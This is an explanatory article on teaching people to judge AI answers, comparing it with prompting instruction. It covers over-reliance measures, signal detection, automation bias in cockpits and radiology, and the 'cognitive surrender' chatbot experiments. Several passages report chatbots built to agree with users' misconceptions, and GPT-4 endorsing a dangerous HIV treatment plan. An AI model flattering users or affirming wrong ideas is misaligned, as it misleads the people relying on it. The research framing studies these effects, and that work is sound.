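# Teaching people to judge AI answers, compared with teaching them to prompt

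## Two skills, and how reliance on AI answers is measured

Anyone who asks an AI chatbot a question needs two skills. Prompting is writing and refining instructions to get a better answer. Evaluation is deciding whether the answer is correct, complete and fit for its purpose. Both belong to AI literacy, which means knowing how AI systems work and fail, and being able to use and assess them. Long and Magerko's 2020 definition, which *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) repeats, lists critical evaluation alongside communicating with AI systems and using them as tools. Because the term covers all of these skills, a course can be called AI literacy training and teach almost nothing but prompting.

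Most experiments on whether a course can teach people to judge AI answers build on research into how people take advice. Their results depend a good deal on what the researchers measure. For example, a lesson can make people reject more wrong answers without making them better at telling which answers are wrong.

### One question, asked well and asked badly

Suppose a traveller wants to know how large a bag she can take into the cabin of a plane. She writes a careful prompt that gives the airline, fare and travel date, requests dimensions in centimetres, and asks about a second, smaller bag. The chatbot's answer covers every item but gives a size limit that the airline dropped last spring. The error comes from the model's training text, which predates the change, so a clearer prompt would still return the old limit.

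Another traveller types "hand luggage size?" and reads that most airlines accept 55 × 40 × 20 cm. He notices that the answer doesn't name any airline and realizes that his may be an exception, so he checks its website. He finds the right limit despite his poor prompt because he saw what the answer was missing.

The two skills overlap. A precise prompt raises the chance of a right answer, and a prompt can also make an answer easier to check, for example by asking for the source of each claim. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk et al., 2026) reports a trial of short teaching videos. The control group was given five general prompting guidelines about clarity and structure. The experimental group was taught to watch for sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with its user. That group was also given five prompting strategies to help with evaluation, including keeping their own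 assumptions out of the prompt, asking for criticism and asking for supporting evidence. But the criticism a model gives is also an AI answer, and someone still has to judge whether it is right.

A mistaken idea in a user's prompt can also make the answer worse without the user noticing. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 students who were new to machine learning fix faulty machine-learning programs using two chatbots, one built to go along with a user's mistaken ideas and the other to correct them. When students had voiced a misconception, 47.4% of their exchanges with the agreeable chatbot ended in unhelpful over-reliance, compared with 3% with the corrective one. The students rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, and in interviews 71% described no difference between them.

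The exact percentages deserve little weight because the study had 24 participants and used a chatbot deliberately tuned to agree. But teaching people to write clear, structured prompts does not address this kind of failure, since a prompt can state a wrong idea clearly. Bo and colleagues list asking good questions, filtering the results and verifying them as separate difficulties for novices.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

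Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence. *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (2022) describes it as following a system even when people could have decided better by ignoring it. Researchers first studied it in aircraft cockpits, and they distinguish between commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. A writer using a spell-checker makes a commission error by accepting a bad correction without opening a dictionary, and an omission error by overlooking a misspelling because it was not underlined in red.

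With chatbots, the traveller who packs by the outdated limit makes an error of commission. If the answer had given the right dimensions but left out the weight limit, and she hadn't thought to ask about it, she would have made an error of omission. Most experiments in this field test only for errors of commission. They show people a wrong answer and record whether they accept it, but a missing caveat gives people nothing to accept or reject.

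Two measures follow from this. Over-reliance is accepting an AI answer that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting one that is right:

over-reliance = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers

under-reliance = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers

The two shares have different denominators, so improving one doesn't have to worsen the other. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to accept each answer scores about 50% on both.

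Both terms describe what people do. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish over-reliance from trust because, to save time, someone may follow a system they distrust. Asking people how much they rely on AI is a weak substitute for observing what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice.

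### The advice experiment

In the standard experiment, a participant answers a question unaided, sees an AI answer to the same question, and then either keeps the first answer or switches. The AI answers are right on some questions and wrong on others, in proportions that the researchers know and often set. A planted error is a mistake that researchers deliberately put into an AI answer to test or train the reader.

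Psychologists developed the design, called the judge-advisor framework, to study how people use advice from other people. Studies with an AI as the advisor became more common from about 2020. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI when they should, and 20 of them used this answer-advice-answer sequence.

The first answer is there to separate reliance from coincidence. If a participant would have said "malignant" anyway and the AI advice is "malignant", the final answer carries no trace of the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore restricts the measurement to cases in which the person and the AI at first disagree and one of them is right. That leaves four possible outcomes:

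| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance) |

From these counts *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) computes two ratios that recur across the literature:

relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

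relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

Among the disagreements, under-reliance is 1 minus the ratio for AI reliance, and over-reliance is 1 minus the ratio for self-reliance. The older "switch fraction", the share of disagreements in which the person switched to the AI's answer, does not distinguish good switches from bad ones.

Studies define reliance differently, which can mislead readers who compare them. If a person and an AI are both wrong at first and the person stays wrong, the traditional count treats the case as over-reliance, while the four-outcome scheme excludes it. Percentages can also have different denominators. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the question-answering teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to be helped, and the AI misled them on 1.7% of the questions they first got right. Those questions include ones the AI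 also got right, so the 1.7% doesn't show that the teams resisted nearly all bad advice, and it can't be compared with a figure for the share of wrong advice accepted.

The choice of participants and AI systems also limits the evidence. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments used mostly lay people or crowd workers, and in seven the researchers simulated the AI. The design also suits chatbots less well than classifiers that output "fraud" or "no fraud". Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a conversation has no single moment of decision, and that a user may use one sentence of a long reply and discard the next.

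Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) partly avoided this problem in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*. They had 77 participants work with a GPT-4 chatbot on three tasks: ranking items for survival in an emergency, summarising an article and planning a trip. They planted plausible misinformation in the chatbot's replies and measured over-reliance by how much of it remained in the finished work. This setup is much closer to ordinary use, and errors in the finished work are easy to count. But Liu and colleagues concede that reasoned reliance cannot be distinguished from blind compliance by outcomes alone, so they also logged clicks, scrolling and pasting. Also, if only the remaining errors are counted, a participant who threw out everything the chatbot wrote would score as well as one who found each error and kept the rest.

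### Telling right from wrong, and merely accepting less

Signal detection theory addresses this gap. It was first used to describe how well people pick out faint signals from noise. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) traces its use for measuring human responses to automated alarms to Meyer's work in 2001. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring AI systems in general as a signal detection task, in which the overseer looks for signs of a problem. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) apply the theory to single pieces of advice, with right advice as the signal and wrong advice as the noise.

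Every answer seems more or less sound to the reader. Right answers seem sounder on average, but impressions vary, so some wrong answers seem sounder than some right ones. The theory assumes that these impressions form two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong, and that the reader accepts any answer above a cutoff. Discrimination, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves. Readiness to accept, written c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between them.

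Researchers cannot see the curves, but they can work back from the shares of answers that people accept:

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of right answers accepted) + z(share of wrong answers accepted)]

The function z turns a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of zero means the person accepts wrong answers as often as right ones. A negative c means the person generally tends to accept answers, and a positive c means they generally tend to reject them.

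In a hypothetical example, a reader judges 100 AI answers, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong. Before any training, the reader accepts 76 of the right answers (95%) and 16 of the wrong ones (80%). The corresponding z values are 1.64 and 0.84, and the difference gives a d′ of about 0.80. One possible lesson only warns the reader that AI systems make things up. Another teaches the reader to recognise and check the kinds of claim that tend to be false.

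| | Before training | After a lesson in suspicion | After a lesson that improves judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 80 | 76 | 60 | 76 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | 16 | 9 | 9 |
| Over-reliance | 80% | 45% | 45% |
| Under-reliance | 5% | 25% | 5% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.77 |
| Readiness to accept, c | −1.24 | −0.27 | −0.76 |
| Correct verdicts, of 100 | 80 | 71 | 87 |

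Both lessons cut over-reliance from 80% to 45%, so they would look equally good in a study that reported only over-reliance. The lesson in suspicion moved the cutoff but left the curves unchanged. The reader rejected seven more wrong answers but also sixteen more right ones, so her correct verdicts fell from 80 to 71, fewer than if she had accepted everything. The lesson in judgement moved the curves further apart, so she rejected seven more wrong answers without rejecting any more right ones.

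Suspicion may still be worth having. If accepting a wrong answer does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as rejecting a right one (16 divided by 7), the suspicious reader is better off than she was before training. For a drug dose, the ratio is surely far higher. But a warning label might work as well, and anyone who claims to have taught evaluation has to show that d′ rose.

Readers need the rates of both over-reliance and under-reliance, or the counts behind them, to know whether an intervention improved judgement, but experiments often don't report both directly. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 13 of the 22 experiments reported over-reliance and only 8 reported under-reliance by name. Some of the others used the ratios from the four-outcome scheme, which include under-reliance under other names.

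A combined score for reliance on AI advice can rise even when people have not become better at telling right advice from wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants received explanations along with the AI's advice. With explanations, "appropriate reliance", a score that combines following right advice and overriding wrong advice, rose by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in the other. But the effect of explanations on following the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. When most of the advice is right, a slight general rise in acceptance is enough to raise the score, and the paper warns against interpreting the gain as better discrimination.

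*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* reports that, in earlier studies, training people to spot AI-made images could improve their ability to tell fake images from real ones, but often made them more sceptical of real images too, as a lesson in suspicion would. Because both effects can happen at once, anyone who counted only the fakes caught would attribute the whole change to skill, even if some of it came from scepticism.

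Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, also distinguish how often people follow an AI from how well they choose when to follow it. They reach this distinction from experimental results that seem contradictory only because the usual definition of reliance mixes the two. Teams of a person and an AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that the person followed it too little. Yet in several of those experiments, most of the loss, by the usual count, came from accepting wrong advice, a sign of following the AI too much.

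To fix this, Guo and colleagues compare three scores. The first is the best result an ideally rational decision-maker could reach from the person's answer, the AI's answer and the facts of the case. The second is the best result possible for someone who follows the AI as often as the participants did but always chooses the best occasions to do so. The third is the participants' actual result. The drop from the first score to the second is the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom, and the drop from the second to the third is the loss from poor discrimination. Guo and colleagues measure both losses in payoffs, so an error matters more where the person's and the AI's chances of being right were far apart. Their method doesn't assume bell curves, but it does need a full statistical model of the task. The two z values are far easier to obtain in a classroom.

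Neither method measures calibration, which is how closely a person's confidence in answers matches how often those answers are right. A person can rank answers well by reliability and still be too confident in all of them.

Measured values of d′ can be low. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on skin lesions, colonoscopy videos, deepfakes, news headlines, product and hotel reviews, and the likelihood that offenders would be rearrested. They looked only at cases where the person and the AI disagreed. On average, people adopted the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Applying the formulas to those averages gives a d′ of roughly 0.43, which is weak discrimination, and a c of roughly 0.63, which indicates a tendency to reject the AI's answer.

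That seems to conflict with the idea of automation bias. The selection of cases must explain part of the conflict. In these cases, the AI contradicted a view that the person had already reached or that the researchers had inferred from a comparison group. Someone who asks a chatbot about a subject she knows nothing about has no first answer to defend. The reader of the 100 answers, with her c of −1.24, is closer to that situation, so a figure from one setting should not be used for the other.

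### When half the answers are wrong

How readily a person should accept an AI's answers depends on how often the AI is right. In Berger and colleagues' data on genuine and fake hotel reviews, an AI classifier was right 87% of the time and people on their own 51%. By their analysis, people could have matched or beaten the strongest alternative procedure in the study by accepting more of the advice, without getting any better at discrimination. In the dataset on news headlines, the AI, an early version of ChatGPT, counted as right on only 52% of the items, so accepting its advice as readily would have been a mistake.

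This matters for the design of training studies, because researchers often include far more wrong answers than people meet in practice. If 5% of answers are wrong and each participant sees 20, the average participant meets one error, which is too few to estimate a rate. Even with the 20 wrong answers in the worked example, the 45% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Making half the answers wrong is the easiest way to get a usable estimate.

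The price becomes visible if the untrained reader and the suspicious reader keep the same acceptance rates and the mix of answers changes:

| Share of AI answers that are wrong | Correct verdicts before training | Correct verdicts after the lesson in suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57.5% | 65% |
| 20% | 80% | 71% |
| 5% | 91% | 74% |

The lesson in suspicion raises overall accuracy by 7.5 points when half the answers in an experiment are wrong, but lowers it by 17 points when 5% are wrong. It lowers accuracy whenever fewer than about 36% of the answers are wrong. Accuracy results from a test with half the answers wrong would therefore favor a course that does harm in everyday use, unless accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a correct one.

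In theory, d′ avoids this problem because it is calculated from the two shares separately, so the mix of answers cancels out. In practice, people change their behaviour depending on how many errors they see. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) preregistered the hypothesis that participants who saw more errors would use the AI less, and that errors on easy tasks would reduce their use more than errors on hard ones. A participant who has just caught several mistakes expects another and reads more carefully. Someone whose chatbot has been right for weeks may not be looking for errors at all, and people tend to miss things that rarely occur. The half-wrong experiment is useful for measuring how well people detect errors while they are searching for them, but it gives little evidence of whether they will search.

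Planted errors may also differ from the ones people encounter at work. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that as models improve, their remaining mistakes become harder to detect because the surrounding text is more convincing. If a researcher's planted errors are easier to detect than a current model's, people trained and tested on them will have a higher d′ in the course than at work.

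## Why people accept the first answer

Psychologists studied why people accept wrong answers from machines long before chatbots existed. Four explanations recur in the research: checking takes effort, fluent text seems competent, seeing an answer first stops people from forming their own, and access to AI raises people's confidence. Fluency is perhaps the most intuitive explanation, but it has the least direct experimental evidence.

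### Checking takes effort

By the 1990s, flight computers had taken over much of the monitoring that airline pilots used to do. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, suspected that the computers were creating new kinds of error while preventing old ones. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew eight short simulated flights.

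The students steered with a joystick and pressed buttons whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. There were 100 such events. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six events, and on another six its recommendation contradicted the gauges or the map. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail and that the other instruments never did.

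Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18, so general inattention can't explain the lapses. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations, although the contrary evidence was on the same screen. Only one of them followed none, and almost a quarter followed all six.

Saving effort is the natural explanation, but the students in Skitka's experiment didn't report that an automated aid made their task easier. In *Black Box Warning*, a commentary on chatbots in medicine, Schwartz, Link and colleagues (2023) describe taking a machine's output at face value as the path of least resistance. They cite Skitka's view that automated cues make people less likely to put effort into looking for other information. Yet students with the aid rated the task as equally difficult and said they had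 tried equally hard. They also steered no better, so if the aid freed any attention, they didn't use it for steering.

It is also unclear whether people in this position fail to look at the other evidence or look at it and discount it. Skitka treats these as rival explanations of why people follow wrong recommendations. A teacher's reminder to look at the evidence would help only people who hadn't looked.

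Professional pilots made these errors too. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which they could make both kinds of error, and tried to make some of them feel accountable for their performance. The attempt had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports the same pattern in experiments with students and commercial pilots. Feeling accountable may not have caused the extra checking, though, since a conscientious pilot may be more likely to do both.

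Mosier and colleagues also found that when the pilots explained their decisions, they tended to "remember" cues that had never appeared. People who believe they checked may be wrong, which is a problem for any study that relies on asking them whether they did.

### Fluent text reads as competent

The cockpit aid displayed short notices, whereas a chatbot writes whole paragraphs, gives reasons, and usually sounds knowledgeable. Fluency is a fair sign that a person knows something about a subject, but it is a much poorer sign in a language model, which can write equally smooth prose when it is wrong. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating AI systems as human, warns that people can mistake fluency for accuracy or expertise.

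In a medical example that is now several model generations old, Schwartz and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for a plan to treat a patient with HIV and a fungal form of meningitis. The plan was detailed and well organised, but it contained two dangerous errors. It recommended starting HIV drugs early, which a clinical trial had found to increase deaths, and it relied mainly on drugs to lower the pressure in the skull when the patient would need fluid drained. Schwartz and colleagues think a non-specialist could easily miss both errors because the text around them sounds so confident. GPT-4 approved the plan when they asked it for an assessment.

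An example like this shows that fluent text can contain serious errors, but not that fluency makes readers accept them. To test that, researchers would have to give people the same wrong answer in polished and clumsy versions, or with and without hedges, and compare how often people accept each. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found no direct test of whether fluency has this effect in the studies it covered.

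Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, attribute uncritical acceptance partly to fluent, confident output. But the chatbot in their experiments always gave its wrong answers confidently and with a short explanation, so they couldn't test whether people would accept less confident answers less often. Exame's *Usuários de IA abrem mão do pensamento crítico e aceitam respostas erradas* (2026), a Brazilian press account, went further and reported that the brain takes an assured answer as a sign of competence and stops checking it, which Shaw and Nave didn't measure.

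People can accept a wrong answer even when it isn't fluently written. The students in the simulator followed about two-thirds of the wrong recommendations, which came as bare notices. Fluency may well add to the effect, and people do seem to question polished output less in real conversations, but how much it contributes is unknown.

### Seeing an answer first

People who work out an answer before seeing the machine's have something to compare it with. If they see the machine's answer first, they may never form their own view, or may form one that leans towards it.

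On this question, writers on medical AI most often cite an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which Sánchez reviews. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each to a standard category for how suspicious it looked. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

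| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists got more than twice as many images right as the inexperienced ones, but even their accuracy was 37 percentage points lower than with correct suggestions. The groups were small, and the simulated system was wrong more often than a hospital would tolerate. The table doesn't include the radiologists' unaided accuracy on the same images, so it can't show how much of the drop the suggestions caused.

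In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with an AI system's markings and once without. When the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called only 23% of the scans unremarkable, compared with 63% when they read the same scans without the markings. Moderately experienced readers dropped from 60% without the markings to 47% with them, and very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each percentage is based on just 30 readings.

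Both experiments fit the idea that people need an answer of their own to resist a wrong one, because experts, unlike beginners, form an impression of a scan almost at once. They also fit the simpler explanation that beginners defer because they know they are often wrong. Experiments that make people answer before they see the AI's suggestion come closer to distinguishing these explanations.

### "Cognitive surrender" and the 80% figure

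Shaw and Nave, researchers at the Wharton School, gave people a real chatbot and let them decide whether to use it. They call the result cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using one's own intuition or reasoning. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over part of a task, such as a multiplication, and keeps control of the rest.

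Their three experiments used seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. The combined analysis covered 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 121 people solved the puzzles alone and 238 had ChatGPT (GPT-4o) built into the survey. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, each with a brief explanation. It behaved normally on other subjects. Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, quotes Shaw's reason for this design, which is that showing people a made-up "AI answer" doesn't reveal whether they would have asked for one, or what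 they would have asked.

People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People who could use the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give a wrong one. These figures include the puzzles on which they never opened the chat, which were slightly less than half of the total.

Press accounts disagree about how often people followed the wrong answers. Constantin (2026), in *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, gives 80%, and Exame gives 73.2%. Both figures are in the paper:

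| Figure | Trials it covers |
|---|---|
| 79.8% | First experiment only; the chatbot's answer was wrong and the participant had opened the chat |
| 73.2% | The same kind of trial, pooled over all three experiments and an extra online sample, including people under time pressure and people paid for right answers |

Neither figure is the share of all wrong answers that people accepted. Counting the puzzles on which they left the chat closed, participants in the first experiment followed the wrong answer on about 42% of the puzzles where the chat was set to be wrong (52.8% × 79.8%). Exame also reports that 93% of users believed the AI straight away when it answered with confidence, but the matching figure in the paper, 92.7%, is how often people followed *right* answers.

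A more serious problem with the 80% figure is that Shaw and Nave didn't record people's answers before they saw the chatbot's, and the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. Someone who thought hard about the ball's price, settled on 10 cents and then saw the chatbot give the same answer would count as a case of surrender.

Wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all the puzzles where the chatbot was set to be wrong, but people opened the chat on only 52.8% of those. If the chatbot made no difference on the others, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points where people did consult it. For every 100 wrong answers that people looked at, they submitted about 80, and in about 27 cases, on balance, they would otherwise have been right. That is still a lot of damage from an optional chatbot, but it is about a third of what the headlines suggest.

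### What time pressure and pay changed

In the second experiment, 485 people could use the chatbot on all but one randomly placed puzzle, and about half had only 30 seconds for each answer. The time limit cut accuracy on the unaided puzzle from 46.9% to 32.6% and on the others from 51.9% to 38.9%. It had no clear effect on how often people followed wrong advice, which they did 74.6% of the time without the limit and 72.3% with it. A pooled analysis of all three experiments did find that people in a hurry were more likely to follow a wrong answer than to correct it, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true effect could be close to zero.

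In the third experiment, about half of the 450 participants received 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. This group rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they looked at, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback.

A lesson in suspicion could also double the rejection of wrong answers. Applying the formulas for discrimination (d′) and readiness to accept (c) to the published averages shows whether that is what happened here:

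| Condition | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.62 | −1.14 |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.19 | −0.76 |
| Second, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.14 | −0.52 |
| Third, no pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 | −1.00 |
| Third, pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 | −0.81 |

These values are rough because they pool many people and cover only the puzzles on which someone opened the chat. People who ran out of time may also have distorted the 30-second row. Still, the last two rows differ widely. People who received pay and feedback followed fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones, so they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones and only a little less ready to accept an answer.

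Nobody had taught the participants anything about AI, so they evidently already had some ability to catch the errors and weren't using it. This is the best support in these experiments for the idea that people accept answers to save effort. Pay and feedback also raised accuracy on the unaided puzzle from 42.4% to 64.2%, so the unpaid group hadn't been trying its hardest with or without a chatbot.

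Shaw and Nave combined pay and feedback in one condition, so their result can't show which of the two mattered. The feedback also pointed out each of the chatbot's mistakes, which ordinary users don't get. Even then, people followed more than half of the wrong answers they looked at.

In a trial of training, if the course ends with a marked test and the control group has no reason to try, researchers may mistake a difference in effort for an effect of the lesson.

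### Access to AI raises confidence

In the first experiment, people with the chatbot rated their confidence in their answers at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for people without it. Accuracy rose much less, from 45.8% of puzzles without the chatbot to about 51% with it, because the chatbot was wrong about half the time. People with the chatbot were therefore worse calibrated, with confidence about 26 points above their accuracy, compared with about 20 points for people who worked alone. People who happened to receive more wrong answers weren't reliably less confident.

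In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave asked people to rate their confidence after each puzzle. People were again more confident with the chatbot available (82.2%) than without it (77.5%), and their confidence didn't differ measurably between right and wrong advice. Still, when the chatbot was available, each 10 points of extra confidence went with 22% higher odds of being right.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who get AI advice are less willing to admit they don't know, even if the advice is wrong and they are paid for accuracy.

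It is less clear whether the extra confidence causes people to accept answers. Shaw and Nave think a fluent answer dampens the doubt that would normally make someone stop and think. But their participants rated their confidence after answering, so accepting an answer could just as well have made them more confident.

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, a 2025 survey by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, asked knowledge workers about tasks they had done with AI at work. Workers who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those who had more confidence in their own ability reported more. Respondents also said that thinking took less effort when they used AI.

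All of this is self-report, which calls for caution. Mosier's pilots remembered cues that weren't there, and most of the students in Bo and colleagues' study saw no difference between a chatbot that misled them and one that corrected them. People who don't notice that they have stopped checking can't report it. A worker who reports less effort may have skipped the checks or had less to do, and the survey didn't measure whether the finished work was right. We also can't tell from a correlation which came first. People may trust AI more on easy tasks, which need less critical thinking anyway.

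Shaw and Nave observed behaviour that gives the survey some support. They measured participants' general trust in AI with a short questionnaire. In the first experiment, people who scored one standard deviation higher on trust had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer once they had opened the chat. People who did better on a short test of reasoning with unfamiliar problems had much lower odds. Participants completed the questionnaire after the puzzles, though, so using the chatbot may have influenced their trust scores.

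### When accepting is reasonable

Someone who accepts answers from a system that is usually right will usually be right too, and will save time. Shaw and Nave concede that deferring to a more accurate system can be the best choice. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) says the same in its account of their work. On this view, the experiments mostly show people following a sensible habit under laboratory conditions designed to make it lead to errors.

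The cockpit experiment is a good test of the objection because the aid was right most of the time. Students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. A student who always obeyed the aid and never looked at a gauge would have scored 88, which is higher than the unaided average. The aided students' own judgement added less than one correct response to that score. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) nevertheless treated the study as cause for alarm about modern cockpits.

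Instead of obeying the aid or working without it, a student could have used it as a prompt and then glanced at the gauges, which were on the same screen and never wrong. That student could have scored well above 88. On average, the students underestimated the aid, thinking its recommendations were right 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. The aid being usually right can't justify following it over the gauges, because the students believed it was wrong almost one time in five and knew the gauges were always right.

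The mammogram study gives the objection more support. A radiologist who copied every suggestion would have been right on 28 of the last 40 images, or 70%. At the accuracies in the table, the inexperienced radiologists would have scored about 62% and the very experienced about 71%. By that count, the inexperienced radiologists lost more by overruling correct suggestions than they gained by overruling wrong ones. However, this count weights all errors equally, and a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary second look.

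Shaw and Nave's first two experiments can't settle the matter. Nobody told the participants that the chatbot would be wrong half the time, and their experience with ChatGPT may have led them to expect much better. They also earned nothing extra for a right answer, so they lost no money by skipping the work. The third experiment is more informative. If people had simply learned from the feedback that the chatbot was unreliable, they should have followed fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones. They followed slightly more of the right ones, so they must have been judging individual answers, which they found worth doing for 20 cents and a lottery ticket. Whether the unpaid group was also reasonable not to bother depends on the consequences of an error, and a wrong answer in a puzzle study had none for them.

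None of these experiments covers a chatbot that is wrong once in 50 or 100 answers, on questions that matter to the person asking. Shaw and Nave also assigned the wrong answers at random, so no kind of puzzle was riskier than another, whereas real errors often follow a pattern that a user could learn from. The chatbot that gave the traveller an outdated bag size may be right about nearly everything else to do with her trip and wrong mainly about rules that have changed recently. Its average accuracy would then be a good reason to accept most of its answers, but not the one about bag size.

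## What training in prompting teaches, and what it does to judgement

A model has to guess at whatever the user leaves out of a prompt, and prompting lessons mostly teach people to leave out less. The usual advice covers the goal, the context, examples, the format and the follow-up. For the traveller with the cabin bag, it might look like this:

| Part of the lesson | What she might write | What it should improve |
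|---|---|---|
| Goal | "I want to avoid paying for my bag at the gate" | The answer addresses her decision instead of the general topic |
| Context | The airline, the fare and the date | The answer fits her case |
| Examples | A packing list she liked on an earlier trip | The model has a pattern to copy that would be hard to describe |
| Format | "A table, in centimetres and kilograms" | She can use the answer without reworking it |
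| Follow-up | "You left out the second bag" | The next answer fills a gap in the first |

A learner can write down her goal, context, examples and format before seeing an answer. But to follow up well, she has to notice that something in the answer is wrong or missing, so this part of a prompting lesson depends on judging the answer.

Many lessons also teach the general techniques of giving the model a role, such as "act as a tax expert", and asking it to reason step by step, which researchers call chain-of-thought prompting.

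### How much technique still matters

Clear requests get better answers than vague ones. In *Less Back-and-Forth*, Ghosh (2026) compared bare prompts, such as "Plan a vacation in Europe" and "Generate code for user input", with versions rewritten from a short checklist. The checklist covered the model's role or rules, the context and the answer format. Three evaluators, each working with one chatbot (ChatGPT, Claude or Grok), scored the answers out of 8.

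The bare prompts averaged 5.67 and the checklist prompts 7.50. When the model first asked the user one to three clarifying questions, the average was 6.67. The checklist raised coding scores most, from 4.67 to 7.83, because the rewritten prompt specified the programming language and what the program should do.

These are large gains, but the test was small and the bare prompts were easy to beat. The people who ran the prompts also scored the answers. Correctness was one of four criteria, along with task completion, clarity and compliance with the stated requirements, so an answer could score higher by fitting the request better without being more accurate.

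Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, measured correctness directly by having models write code and running it against tests. They used 218 programming tasks and five kinds of prompt: a plain request, one with two examples, one asking the model to think step by step, one with both good and faulty examples of reasoning, and one asking the model to reason in code. Six models, in three pairs of an older and a newer version, produced 19,620 programs.

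The results differed by model family. Structured prompts helped GPT-4o less than they had helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, and some made the results worse. The newer Qwen model still benefited substantially from examples, including the faulty ones. The newer Mistral model kept its gains from the faulty examples but gained less from thinking step by step.

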